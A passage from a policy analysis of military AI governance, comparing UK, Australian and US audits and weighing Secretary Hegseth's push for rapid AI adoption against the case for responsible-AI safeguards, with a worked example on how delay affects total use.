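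The officers who wrote the statements in this self-assessment are responsible for the work they describe. The published summary includes none of the auditable evidence behind the statements. The ministry concludes that governance matches the level of AI activity, but gives no figures for either. It also urges action on "the report's recommendations", but the published version doesn't list any. The summary describes the officers' concerns without giving the number of systems that have missed a performance target.

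The UK Parliament's Defence Committee has held an inquiry into AI in defence, which covered procurement, data and skills but did not audit compliance with the principles. The committee concluded that Britain was not moving fast enough, according to Forces News' *Britain to pursue ethical approach with deployment of AI on the battlefield*. Recent work listed on the National Audit Office's *Defence and national security* page includes reviews of the Ministry of Defence's accounts and advice on cyber security.

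The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) lists Defence's governance and assurance among its audit priorities, which could include AI. Mallesons' *AI governance in government* explains that the ANAO's published audit of AI governance examined the tax office, not Defence.

### The argument over speed

The auditors and Secretary Hegseth both want the department to adopt AI quickly, but they disagree about what slows it down. In the January 2026 strategy, Hegseth ranked the risk of moving too slowly above the risk of "imperfect alignment". The strategy does not define alignment, which usually means how closely a model's behaviour matches what its designers and users want. Hegseth argues that military AI is a race, and that a force that gives new systems to troops early, collects their feedback within days and sends out improvements will learn faster than its enemy. In a speech that month at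 the rocket company SpaceX, he called the department's committee cycles, which last months or years, "unacceptable".

This argument has some merit, since troops will find faults that no tester thought of. But in the strategy, the Department of War doesn't estimate how much harm delay has done or how much a badly aligned system might do. It also applies the same ranking to projects with very different dangers. One of the seven leading projects builds agents for office work, while another covers everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps in finding and attacking a target.

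GAO argues that the department has to develop AI responsibly so that troops can adopt it "quickly and confidently". The idea comes from the department's own *Pathway*, which said that uncertainty makes people hesitate and trust speeds adoption. This is plausible, but there appears to be no public comparison of how quickly troops adopted similar systems with and without these safeguards.

*Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), a letter to Ministry of Defence staff, cites Ukraine's experience as proof that Britain must go faster and promises to apply AI "responsibly and ethically", but gives no figures from Ukraine. In the 2025 summary, the ministry reported that clear rules had given project teams more confidence and helped companies understand what it wanted, but this also came from the people running the policy. The ministry's *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024) adds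 that adopting AI depends partly on whether suppliers and universities trust the ministry to use it responsibly. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how disruptive a breakdown with a supplier can be.

The American audits offer some indirect evidence about delays. GAO's earlier finding that major weapons programmes take about 12 years to deliver a first usable capability supports Hegseth's complaint about slowness, and so do the 29 unfinished tasks in the *Pathway*. Neither proves that safeguards cause the delay, since some of it comes from technical faults that tests merely reveal. Four components had trouble while the council was not meeting, which suggests that weak coordination can also cause delays. But their examples concerned setting up oversight and do not show that any system reached troops later as a result.

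Whether extra preparation is worth the delay depends partly on how long a model stays in use. Suppose 1,000 analysts could use a new model. If the department fields it after two months, 30% of them use it. If the department spends three more months on testing and training, 50% do. Over two years, including preparation, the faster rollout gives 22 months of use by 300 people, or 6,600 analyst-months, and the slower one gives 19 months by 500 people, or 9,500. The delay increases total use if it raises the share of analysts who use the model from 30% to at least 35%.

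Suppose a better model replaces the tool after six months. The fast version gets 1,200 analyst-months and the slow one 500. Rapid replacement therefore strengthens Hegseth's case, unless teams can reuse most of their evidence for the next model.

Using a tool more is beneficial only if the tool is trustworthy. In 2003, Patriot missile crews trusted their software, and that trust contributed to the deaths of friendly airmen.

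The department could collect better evidence with little extra work. Hegseth has already ordered it to track how fast projects deploy, how much people use them and how they affect missions, and to base future funding mainly on use and mission impact. The strategy does not require it to track serious errors, accidents or withdrawn versions. If officials recorded these too, they could compare projects that went through a Responsible AI assessment with similar projects that did not. The projects would have to be similar because teams building dangerous systems are likely to do more checks and may also have more accidents.
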